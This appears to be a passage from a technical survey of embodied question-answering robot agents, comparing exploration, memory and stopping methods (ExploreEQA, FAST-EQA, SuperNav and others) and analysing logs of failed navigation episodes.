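After each step the VLM also answers the question, which in this test has four options. Its confidence in that answer is a poor guide to when the robot should stop exploring. Ren and colleagues found that it often gave a highly confident answer while the robot faced an empty wall. They also asked the model whether it could answer from the current view, and used the probability of "Yes" as a relevance score. This score was often too low, never rising above 0.5 in most of the episodes that ended with a correct answer.

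Their solution is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. Let r be the relevance of the current image and p(y) the model's probability for answer y. The case against y is

e(y) = r·(1 − p(y))

which is large only if the image is relevant and the model still thinks y is unlikely. (The paper uses the negative of this quantity.) An irrelevant image has an r near zero, so it counts against nothing, however confident the model is.

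The threshold for removing an answer from the list is set using practice episodes with known answers. Suppose there are nine, and for each we record the model's highest score against the correct answer at any point in the episode. In order, the nine values are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.70. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth value, 0.40. If a new episode is like the practice ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. The correct answer therefore has at least an 80% chance of staying on the list throughout the episode.

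Now the robot has to find a black suitcase that could be in the bedroom, living room, storage room or dining room.

| View | Relevance | Probabilities, in that order | Case against each | Answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.1 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | All four |
| Hall with two open doors | 0.5 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.45, 0.45 | Bedroom, living room |
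| Suitcase beside a television | 0.9 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.86, 0.86 | Living room |

The robot stops at the third view because only one answer is left. With a rule based on the model's raw confidence, it would have stopped at the wall and answered "bedroom". If the robot runs out of steps with several answers left, or none, it gives the model's top answer from the most relevant view.

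The guarantee limits mistakes across all episodes, so the error rate among the robot's confident answers can be higher. At 80% coverage, at most 20% of all episodes can end with a single wrong answer on the list. If the robot narrows the list to one answer in only half of its episodes, those mistakes could be 40% of its confident answers. The guarantee also requires the new buildings and questions to come from the same distribution as the practice ones. It doesn't apply in a hospital if the threshold was set in family homes, so distribution shift is still a problem for an agent whose navigator was never trained.

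### Results in simulation and on a robot

Ren and colleagues tested the agent on HM-EQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions about 267 scanned buildings. GPT-4V wrote the questions from random views, and people removed those that were too easy or mentioned objects that weren't there. The step limit is three times the square root of the floor area, or 60 steps for 400 square meters.

In a test of the search alone, the robot used all its steps, answered from the view with the highest relevance, and got 58.4% of the questions right. Guidance from the VLM helped most early on, at 20% to 30% of the robot's steps. Leaving out either the local or the global value made the agent no better than plain frontier exploration. The biggest gains came on questions that name a place, such as whether there are towels in the bathroom. A question like "Where is the piano?" gives the model few clues about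 where to look, and the robot has to search most of the home anyway.

Ren and colleagues attribute most of the wrong answers to the VLM, which often answered incorrectly with the object in view. Two further experiments support this. Training the VLM only to answer, on 300 of the questions, raised accuracy on the other 200 from 56.2% to 68.1%. Replacing it with GPT-4V, without extra training, raised accuracy on the full set from 58.4% to 73.9%, although GPT-4V also chose the directions to explore. The gain of about 12 points from better answering alone would hardly have been possible if the robot had rarely seen the object.

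The stopping experiment used 300 questions for calibration and 200 for testing. The calibrated agent needed about 71% of its allowed steps to reach 58% accuracy, while a rule that used the raw relevance score needed 85%. A rule based on how concentrated the answer probabilities were did much worse, because it stopped at irrelevant views.

They also ran six trials with a wheeled Fetch robot in three home-like and office-like places. The calibrated rule and the raw relevance rule both got four right, but the calibrated one stopped earlier in two of the trials. In both failures, the robot found what it needed, but the VLM misread the view. One view showed the monitor it had to locate, on the ground under a board, and the other showed elevators with a "2" on them for a question about the floor. Six trials are a very small sample.

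### OpenEQA's first exploration scores

OpenEQA's active setting produced similar results in 2024. Majumdar and colleagues used plain frontier exploration that ignored the question, then gave the models images from the route. They also tested the same models on images from recorded tours of the same homes.

| Answerer | After exploring | From a recorded tour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no images | 35.5% | 35.5% |
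| GPT-4 with image captions | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4V | 41.8% | 46.6% |
| People | – | 85.1% |

The published table repeats the human score of 85.1% in the exploring column, but those people watched the tours and did no exploring. GPT-4V scored 43 points lower than they did when it explored and 38 points lower when it was given the tour. The 5-point difference is within the margins of error, which are about 3 points for each score. Giving GPT-4V a reasonable walk through the home still left it far below human accuracy. Better navigation could add more than the tour did, because a tour isn't a perfect route for any particular question and GPT-4V saw only 50 frames of it.

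The exploring agent was also slow. GPT-4V's efficiency score was 7.5%, less than a fifth of its answer score, so it typically took several times as long as the scripted tour. Majumdar and colleagues think the long routes made its answers worse by filling the model's input with irrelevant images.

### Better places to look

A robot that only explores frontiers can miss evidence in a part of the kitchen that it has already mapped from the doorway. Fine-EQA, the agent that Jiang and colleagues built alongside their benchmark, therefore switches between two kinds of search. It begins with frontiers and semantic values, much like ExploreEQA, while a VLM labels regions of the map with names such as "kitchen" and "bedroom". A language model has ranked these regions by their relevance to the question. When the robot finds a highly ranked region, the software hides the rest of the map and sends the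 robot to the most promising points inside it. Visited points lose value, and a limit on the search of each region keeps the robot from staying there indefinitely.

On HM-EQA, Fine-EQA answered 56.0% of the questions correctly and traveled 54 meters on average. ExploreEQA scored 50.4% in the same comparison and traveled 94 meters. The reduction in distance is convincing, but the gain in accuracy is less so, because Ren and colleagues had reported 58.4% for ExploreEQA when it used all its steps. On OpenEQA, Fine-EQA also improved on GPT-4V much more in efficiency (29.2% against 7.5%) than in accuracy (43.3% against 41.8%).

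*FAST-EQA* (Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues, 2026) looks for doors that could lead the robot to relevant rooms. If the question is about a bed and the robot is in the kitchen, searching more of the kitchen isn't much use, so the robot should leave. A language model first lists the relevant rooms and the objects to find in them. The software then searches the floor map for free points with obstacles close by on both sides, and treats clusters of these points as likely doorways. It gives priority to large clusters near unexplored space. If the robot sees a relevant room from outside, an image-matching model finds the part of the picture that looks most like that room and steers the robot toward it. Once inside, the robot turns in a full circle.

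In a test on 100 HM-EQA questions, replacing the doorways with ordinary frontiers lowered accuracy from 76% to 67% and left the number of steps almost unchanged. The difference is nine questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but removing any other single component lowered accuracy less. On all 500 questions the agent scored 69.2%, compared with 58.4% for ExploreEQA. Doorways don't explain all of that lead, because the agent used GPT-4o for its final answers and ExploreEQA used a much weaker VLM.

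### What to keep

A robot that has walked through six rooms has far more images than a model can process well at once. FAST-EQA keeps only a few images for each object in the question, chosen by how well they match the object's name and by a VLM's rating of how useful they are for answering. To compare the curtains in two rooms, it keeps one small set of images for each room's curtains. Its memory therefore doesn't grow with the length of the walk.

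*GraphEQA* (Saxena, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) builds a scene graph, a structured record of the space and its objects, and updates it as the robot moves. The VLM plans from this graph and from images relevant to the question. The graph shows how places and objects relate, and the images preserve details that a list of objects would lose, such as whether a lamp is on. Saxena and colleagues report that the system answered more questions correctly than earlier agents, in fewer planning steps. They also ran it in real homes and offices.

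Yang and colleagues' 3D-Mem stores groups of objects as ordinary images. For each frontier, it also saves an image looking toward the unexplored part of the home. A single VLM sees both sets of images and either picks a frontier to visit or stops and answers from what it already has.

The next table brings together the scores that Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues collected. Steps are a share of the limit for each home.

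| Agent | HM-EQA accuracy | HM-EQA steps | OpenEQA exploring score | OpenEQA efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreEQA | 58.4% | 52% | 46.9% | 23.4% |
| Fine-EQA | 56.0% | 54% | 43.3% (all questions) | 29.2% |
| GraphEQA | 63.5% | 20% | 30.1% (all questions) | – |
| 3D-Mem | 50.4% | 63% | 52.6% | 42.0% |
| FAST-EQA | 69.2% | 65% | 49.0% | 27.7% |

GraphEQA needed by far the fewest steps on HM-EQA but scored lowest on OpenEQA when other researchers reran it. 3D-Mem came last on HM-EQA and first on OpenEQA. The value of a memory design probably doesn't change that much between two sets of questions about scanned homes. The answering models differ, the OpenEQA scores mix the full 557 questions with a subset of 184, and some entries are reruns. At least one entry is also wrong or mismatched, since Ren and colleagues got their 58.4% using all the allowed steps, not 52% of them.

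The best OpenEQA score here, 52.6%, is about 11 points above GPT-4V's in 2024 and more than 30 points below what people scored from the tours. These agents all predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap is probably out of date.

The number of steps also doesn't fully measure how long an agent takes. On the same hardware, Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues measured 2.5 seconds per step for FAST-EQA, 4.9 for ExploreEQA and 14.5 for 3D-Mem. With nearly equal numbers of steps on HM-EQA, 3D-Mem would take more than five times as long as FAST-EQA.

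### Imagining the view from the next room

An agent could also try to predict what it would see before it moves. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *World-in-World* using world models, image or video generators that produce a possible next view from the current view and a planned movement. A VLM with 72 billion parameters proposes several plans, the world model generates images for each, and the agent carries out the plan whose images look most useful. The agent can also use these images as extra evidence for its answer.

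On 184 OpenEQA questions, the VLM alone scored 45.7%. Adding one of 16 world models gave scores between 45.7% and 48.6%, and the number of steps stayed between 20 and 21. The best gain is 3 points, which is about the margin of error for a set of this size, and picking the best of 16 probably exaggerates it. But none of the 16 lowered the score, so there may be a small real benefit. Adding a world model takes a lot of computation, because it has to run for several imagined routes before each decision.

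The same method helped much more when the task was to reach the place shown in a photograph, raising the success rate from 35.4% to 46.5%, or 16 more successes in 144 attempts. A rough guess about what lies to the left can be enough to choose a direction, but not to determine the color of a mug that hasn't appeared in any camera image.

The best results came from generators with additional training on views from scanned homes, none of which were test homes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report that in unseen places the generators may ignore the planned movement or fall back on what was common in their training videos. The resulting images look plausible but are wrong. The world model therefore also has difficulty with unfamiliar buildings, and its errors can send the robot the wrong way.

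### Stopping at a decisive image

Calibrated stopping requires a list of possible answers. Ren and colleagues suggest having a model write this list for open questions, but *EfficientEQA* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) does without one. Its agent scores how well each new image matches the question and tracks the average and standard deviation of these scores. Most images of a home have little to do with a question about, for example, the outdoor grill. When an image scores more than three standard deviations above average, the agent takes this image to show the answer and stops, though never before the tenth step. GPT-4o then answers from the five best-matching images.

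On 100 HM-EQA questions without answer options, the agent scored 54.3% and took 30.2 steps on average, while ExploreEQA scored 39.0% and took 38.9 steps. GPT-4o without images scored 29.5%. ExploreEQA used a weaker VLM, so the comparison with it is weak evidence of how the stopping rule affects answers. ExploreEQA also couldn't use its own stopping method, which needs answer options, and this may explain part of the difference of almost 9 steps.

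When only the threshold changed, the agent scored 47.8% in 28.9 steps at one standard deviation and 54.3% in 30.2 steps at three. Waiting for a more striking image seems to raise the score by about 6.5 points and add roughly one step. The number of images given to GPT-4o mattered less, as the agent scored 51.3% with the single best image and 53.5% with ten.

Cheng and colleagues calculate that an ordinary image has only a 0.13% chance of passing the three-deviation threshold, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution with a known average and spread. When both are estimated from ten images, the chance for the next image is closer to 1%, though it shrinks as the walk continues. A more basic limitation is that some questions can't be answered from a single image. To count the chairs in a home, the agent has to keep exploring after its first excellent view of a chair.

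### The same reasoning model in nearly every agent

Most of these comparisons change both the search method and the answering model. A test in *SuperNav-1.5*, from November 2026, avoids this by running five of its six agents on GPT-6.1-sol. The test asks 150 questions in realistic simulated interiors. Answers must be exactly right, and failing to stop or running out of time counts as wrong.

| Agent | Reasoning model | Correct answers | Accuracy |
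|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNav-1.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | 131 | 87.3% |
| SuperNav | GPT-6.1-sol | 122 | 81.3% |
| FAST-EQA | GPT-6.1-sol | 83 | 55.3% |
| 3D-Mem | GPT-6.1-sol | 49 | 32.7% |
| GraphEQA | GPT-6.1-sol | 42 | 28.0% |
| Uni-NaVid | Its own 7B model | 33 | 22.0% |

With the same reasoning model, accuracy ranged from 28% to 87%. This 59-point gap is far larger than any gain from perfect routes in the 2018 and 2019 tests, as expected from the accounting identity when the answerer is stronger.

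SuperNav gives the reasoning model a set of navigation tools and lets it direct the search. For example, the model can pick a point in an image, and the software drives the robot there. SuperNav-1.5 adds a floor map divided into colored areas, and the model can attach notes to places, each with a name, a description and any facts worth keeping. A small VLM also captions images taken along the way, so an area the robot has only passed still gets a short description. When the model chooses a note or an unvisited area, the A* path planner works out the route.

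The new memory accounts for only a small part of the 59 points. SuperNav already scored 81.3% without it, and the nine more questions it answered correctly with the memory could partly be due to chance. The memory made a clearer difference on 150 tasks in which the robot had to find several objects in order, because remembering places helps most when the robot has to return to them. SuperNav completed 34.0% of these tasks without it, 35.3% with a memory design borrowed from another system, and 52.0% with the new one, all with the same cameras and movement software.

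The much larger gap between SuperNav and FAST-EQA is harder to explain. FAST-EQA follows a fixed procedure of listing rooms, finding doors and turning around, whereas SuperNav's reasoning model can change its plan at any time. This flexibility could matter a lot with a strong model. But SuperNav also has four cameras, and its developers ran the older agents on questions those agents weren't designed for. About half of the questions are single-choice and another 18 are yes-or-no, so guessing would earn a fair number of points. Some of the low scores may therefore come from agents that never returned a valid answer.

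The test also has no condition with images from correct routes and no condition without images. It therefore shows that the rest of the agent matters a great deal apart from the reasoning model, but not how much of that effect comes from getting to the right place. It doesn't report step counts for the questions, so an agent may have been more accurate only because it searched for much longer.

### Are separately built parts still a weakness?

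PACMAN failed partly because its navigator and answerer were trained separately. The newer agents are at least as modular, since their VLM, mapping software and path planner were never trained together, but they avoid several of the older problems. A planner such as A* doesn't imitate an expert, so it can't drift from an expert route or fall into copying its previous action. If the robot ends up half a meter to the side, the planner computes a new path from there. Frontier exploration also includes the searching that expert routes left out. If the robot finds no fireplace in one room, it moves on to the next frontier.

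A bad choice of destination can still waste many steps. Ren and colleagues found that when the robot relied too heavily on the VLM, it made fast progress at first and then did worse, because the model sometimes overrated an irrelevant area. But misjudging where things are likely to be doesn't make the next movement harder to carry out.

The mismatch between searching and answering persists in another form, because a VLM that confidently answers a question while looking at a blank wall has much the same fault as PACMAN's answerer had. Conformal prediction corrects this by fitting the stopping threshold to the images a particular explorer collects and the scores a particular VLM gives them. This makes the two parts somewhat dependent on each other again. Although the agent needs no training in houses, anyone who replaces the explorer or the VLM has to recalibrate with data from houses, using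 a few hundred questions with known answers.

Poor views are the other remaining problem. A frontier gives a good view of unmapped floor but may be a bad spot for reading a thermostat. Ren and colleagues found that extra steps didn't improve answers about the state of objects, such as whether the air conditioning is on, because these objects tend to be small and need a close look. Since something on a sofa may be visible only from the front, they tried recording the direction from which each place had looked promising, which raised accuracy from 58.4% to 59.3%. A better path planner wouldn't help, because the robot already reaches the point it was sent to. The part of the agent that chooses destinations has to pick a spot and angle that give the view needed to answer the question.

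## What the logs of individual failed episodes show

An average score measures how often an agent fails but doesn't show what it did wrong. In 2026, several research groups examined failed episodes one at a time and sorted them by what went wrong. Most of the agents were large pretrained models with no training in houses. Few of the episodes involved EQA, so some of this evidence bears on EQA only indirectly.

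### Sorting failures by where the agent ended up

*Uni-LaViRA* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent on six navigation benchmarks, including MP3D-EQA. At each stop, the agent looks in four directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large vision-language model, chooses a direction, a smaller model picks a target in that view, and path-planning software steers the agent there. The agent ran 100 episodes from each benchmark three times, for 1,800 trials in total.

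A program then sorted the failures by simple rules based on the length of the agent's path, its final distance from the goal, and whether it had come close enough to the goal at any point.

| What happened | Failures | Share | Average final distance | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early at the wrong target | 319 | 45.8% | 11.0 m | 11.9 m |
| Reached the goal but didn't stop there | 172 | 24.7% | 3.7 m | 14.3 m |
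| Gave a wrong answer (EQA only) | 136 | 19.5% | – | – |
| Approached the goal but stopped short | 48 | 6.9% | 4.1 m | 9.6 m |
| Wandered and got lost | 22 | 3.2% | 9.5 m | 30.2 m |

The agent most often stopped early at the wrong target when it had to follow written directions. These stops ended 26% of trials on Room-to-Room and 34% on RxR, a similar task with directions about four times as long.

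The table doesn't show how many EQA failures were due to navigation. The agent answered correctly in 164 of 300 trials (54.7%), which leaves 136 wrong answers. The table lists the same number, so the program must have put every EQA failure in one category, wherever the agent had ended up. Ding and colleagues write that in most of these failures the agent reached the right area and then misjudged a visual detail, such as taking dark brown furniture for black, but these counts can't confirm that.

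The other shares are approximate, because the categories add up to 697 failures while the published success rates imply about 767. The average distances also look too small to include all the failures on the drone benchmark, where the agent finished an average of 84 meters from its goal.

When the agent notices a mistake, it can return to any earlier stop, and the model then receives the images from the failed path before it chooses a new direction. Without this ability, success on Room-to-Room fell from 60.7% to 50.0%, but EQA accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 51.7%, a difference of 9 answers in 300. In one successful EQA episode, the agent considered an oven, went back to an earlier stop, found the right view and answered "silver".

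On Room-to-Room and EQA, backtracking helped only when the agent also kept a written checklist of its remaining tasks. Without the checklist, the agent succeeded on 49.3% of Room-to-Room trials with backtracking and 49.0% without it. On EQA, it scored 48.7% with backtracking and 50.3% without it. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent can't correct its course without a stable plan. But on RxR and two object-search benchmarks, backtracking added 5 to 7 points even without the checklist.

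### Eighteen failures by a strong agent

In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 14 general-purpose models much less help. Each model could request one forward-facing color image at a time, move forward 25 centimeters, turn 15 degrees or stop. It had no map, depth image or coordinates, and no signal when it bumped into something.

One test used 100 Room-to-Room episodes in unseen homes, again with a 3-meter limit for success. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in an average of 82.3% of episodes over three runs, and a human tester with the same controls succeeded in 94%. Zhou and colleagues then examined one run in which the model failed 18 episodes.

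This task gives the agent directions, which EQA doesn't, so the failures are only indirect evidence about navigation in EQA. An EQA agent looking for a car doesn't have to work out which door an instruction refers to, but it also gets no hint about where to go.

| Main cause | Failures | Median final distance | Median actions used, out of 500 | Came within 3 m at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
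| Wrong object or branch | 7 | 10.1 m | 77 | 1 |
| Wrong place to stop | 5 | 3.6 m | 73 | 1 |
| Search that kept widening | 4 | 16.3 m | 448 | 3 |
| Obstacles the agent couldn't detect | 2 | 7.9 m | 225 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute 11 of the 18 failures (the first and third rows) to the agent matching the directions to the most salient option at a branch and never undoing that choice. In 14 of the 18 episodes, the correct alternative had been in view.

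In one episode, the directions mention "the glass info panes". The agent turns right from a doorway and sees a red carpet running past a glass display case of framed paintings. It immediately identifies the case as the panes and walks the length of it. At the far end, it faces another doorway with the carpet continuing through it. The correct route goes through this doorway, but the agent turns back to the case and stops there, 9.5 meters from the goal. It has used 56 of its 500 actions, leaving enough to look around beyond the doorway and return many times.

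In one episode, the agent had directions to a fire extinguisher. It followed a red carpet through six rooms, looking only straight ahead. After 107 actions it wrote that it might have gone too far, but it kept going and stopped at a different extinguisher, 34 meters from the goal.

All 18 episodes ended because the agent chose to stop, seven of them after fewer than 100 actions. In 15 of the closing messages, the agent wrote that it couldn't confirm it had arrived. Calibrated stopping, as in ExploreEQA, could make the agent keep looking when it has this kind of doubt. This would work only if the agent expressed less doubt when it succeeded, which is unknown because this analysis covered only failures.

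Three buildings account for 11 of the 18 failures, and one of them, a palace museum, accounts for six. These buildings have repetitive architecture, so their doorways look alike. Nine of the 18 episodes also failed in the other two runs, which suggests that the difficulty of the place or the directions mattered more than chance. Comparing the buildings' failure rates would also require the number of successful episodes in each.

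### Failures in question answering and object search

Zhou and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 questions from HM-EQA. It answered 81% correctly, compared with 87% for a human tester. They sorted its 19 rejected answers by cause:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong room or object | 6 |
| Misread what was in view | 3 |
| Unfinished search | 1 |
| Blocked movement | 1 |
| Corrupted answer options | 1 |
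| Disputed | 7 |

In the seven disputed cases, the agent's answer seemed defensible or the question was ambiguous. If all seven answers were counted as right, the agent's score would be 88%.

That leaves 11 clear failures by the agent. In eight, it didn't get the right evidence, and in three, it had the evidence but misread it. These counts are some of the most direct data on the navigation diagnosis for a recent agent, and they somewhat support it. But the label "wrong room or object" covers both going to the wrong place and misunderstanding which object the question is about, and better navigation would fix only the first. With so few cases, relabeling two or three could also change the balance.

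Object search is closer to navigation in EQA than following directions is, because the agent gets only the name of an object. In 300 such episodes, the same model failed 63 times. In 39 of these failures, the target was visible in the images the agent received before it stopped. In one case, it stopped in front of a television that was missing from the dataset's labels, so the simulator measured its distance to another spot 18 meters away. In another 16 failures, the agent did not finish searching, and in five it went to the wrong object.

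Strict distance limits can have a similar effect. In every failure recorded in *Ask to Evolve* (2026), the agent identified the right target but stopped too far away. In one episode, the limit was 0.25 meters and the agent stopped 0.73 meters from a bookcase, which would have been close enough to answer most questions about it. Navigation scores can therefore overstate how often an agent lacks a useful view, although an object seen from across a room may still look too small for the agent to answer questions about it.

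### Landmarks that look different in a new home

In *Instruction-as-State*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied failures of their agent, S-EGIU, which, unlike those above, had trained in a set of homes. S-EGIU divides written directions into clauses, picks the clause that best matches the current view, and then gives more weight to the words in that clause that match the view.

On REVERIE, a task in which the directions describe a distant object to find, S-EGIU succeeded in 74.9% of episodes in familiar homes and 48.4% in new ones. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. In a new home, an expected landmark may look different or be in an unexpected place, so the agent picks the wrong clause of the directions and bases later decisions on that mistake. Differences in layout, appearance and lighting also make it harder to match words to parts of the image.

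The logs show three common kinds of failure. The agent confuses similar doors or hallways, it moves on to the next clause of its instructions too early or too late when a landmark is partly hidden, or its small errors accumulate on long routes. In one Room-to-Room episode, the agent followed the directions until the last step and then stopped at the wrong doorway.

Liu and colleagues don't count these failures or compare them with failures in familiar homes, so we can't tell how much of the 27-point gap each kind explains. Their description resembles what Zhou and colleagues found, since both agents could recognize a doorway but chose the wrong one. Although an EQA agent has no list of clauses to follow, it still has to connect "the chair in the kitchen" with a kitchen that may look unlike any it has seen.

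### What has changed since 2018

After reinforcement learning, PACMAN often overshot the target and kept moving until it ran out of actions. Claude Opus 5.5 ended all 18 of its failed Room-to-Room episodes by stopping, usually with most of its actions unused.

Aimless wandering also seems less common, at least in strong agents, and accounts for only 22 of the failures Ding and colleagues classified. Weaker models can still fail to get anywhere. The small VLM that Garg and colleagues tested did, partly because of their stopping rule.

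Agents still sometimes reach the goal and then move away from it. In new homes, the student-forcing agent of Anderson and colleagues came within 3 meters of the goal and then failed in 6.6% of Room-to-Room episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 5 of 100 episodes in the run that Zhou and colleagues examined, and averaged 2.4% over three runs. The comparison is rough because agents in the newer version of the benchmark move in small steps instead of jumping between fixed viewpoints. The overall failure rate fell much more, from 78% to 18%, so leaving the goal now accounts for a larger share of failures.

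Agents now often stop too early, including in tasks other than question answering. In *SCOPER* (2026), a test of household tasks that include handling objects, premature stops ended 30% to 55% of failed episodes, depending on the model. Some agents also reached the goal but kept going. Stopping at that point would have raised success by up to 9 to 12 points, while perfect perception of every visible object raised it by only 2 to 4.

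Current agents can go back after a mistake, unlike navigators trained by behavior cloning that had never practiced it, but they don't always do so. Claude Opus 5.5 turned back in only three of its 18 failures, and each time it was too late to help. *RoboQuest* (2026) identified the first thing that went wrong in more than 1,200 failed episodes of three leading models on physical tasks. Most began with missing evidence or a bad decision, and fewer with a badly executed movement.

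Agents also still struggle to recognize fine detail after they arrive, as the three misread HM-EQA answers show. PACMAN's answerer had the same weakness, but it was harder to notice because PACMAN so rarely got close to its target.

### From a log to a cause

Researchers choose the failure categories, and their choices affect the results. An agent that passes the goal and then stops at the wrong object could count as a stopping failure or a recognition failure. *AgenticJevNav* (2026), which sorts 16 failures from 60 trials of a searching robot, states that its categories record outcomes and don't establish causes.

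Zhou and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to diagnose its own failures, in separate sessions. It first read only the text logs, then checked each diagnosis against the camera images. After seeing the images, it revised all 18 diagnoses, changing the details of 16 and the category of two. No person independently checked the results. The sample is also small, so even if every diagnosis is right, 11 out of 18 is compatible with a true share from about 36% to 83%.

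*GG-Nav* (2026) automates some of this judgment by using the simulator's record of which objects were in each image to assign every failure to a stage. If the target never entered the camera's view, the failure counts as an exploration failure. If the target was in view but the agent never identified it, the failure counts as a grounding failure, meaning the agent didn't connect the name to the object. Later rules cover losing track of the target, not reaching it and stopping in the wrong place. Applying the first rule to EQA would directly test Wu and colleagues' claim that the agent hardly ever sees the object.

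Remedies inferred from logs need to be tested by experiment. In 10 of the 18 failures, the agent had walked against an obstacle without any signal that it wasn't moving. Tools that estimate the agent's position and draw a map could have revealed this, but when Zhou and colleagues added them, average success barely changed, from 82.3% to 82.7%. Letting the agent choose between single steps and a list of nearby places to walk to raised it to 85.7%, and combining this choice with the tools raised it to 88.0%.

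Judging by the logs, the agent also seems to backtrack too little. But SmartWay, an older system with a built-in backtracking step, succeeded on only 65% of the same episodes when it used Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't show that backtracking is useless, because SmartWay differs in many other ways, including a fixed procedure that limits what the model can decide.

*ROAM-Bench* (2026) tests why agents fail on questions that require exploration. Before the agent gives its final answer, the experiment adds either relevant images from the agent's own route or views of the target that it missed, and changes nothing else. If the agent's own images are enough to correct the answer, it had found the evidence but failed to use it, whereas if only the missed views correct the answer, it had failed to find the evidence.
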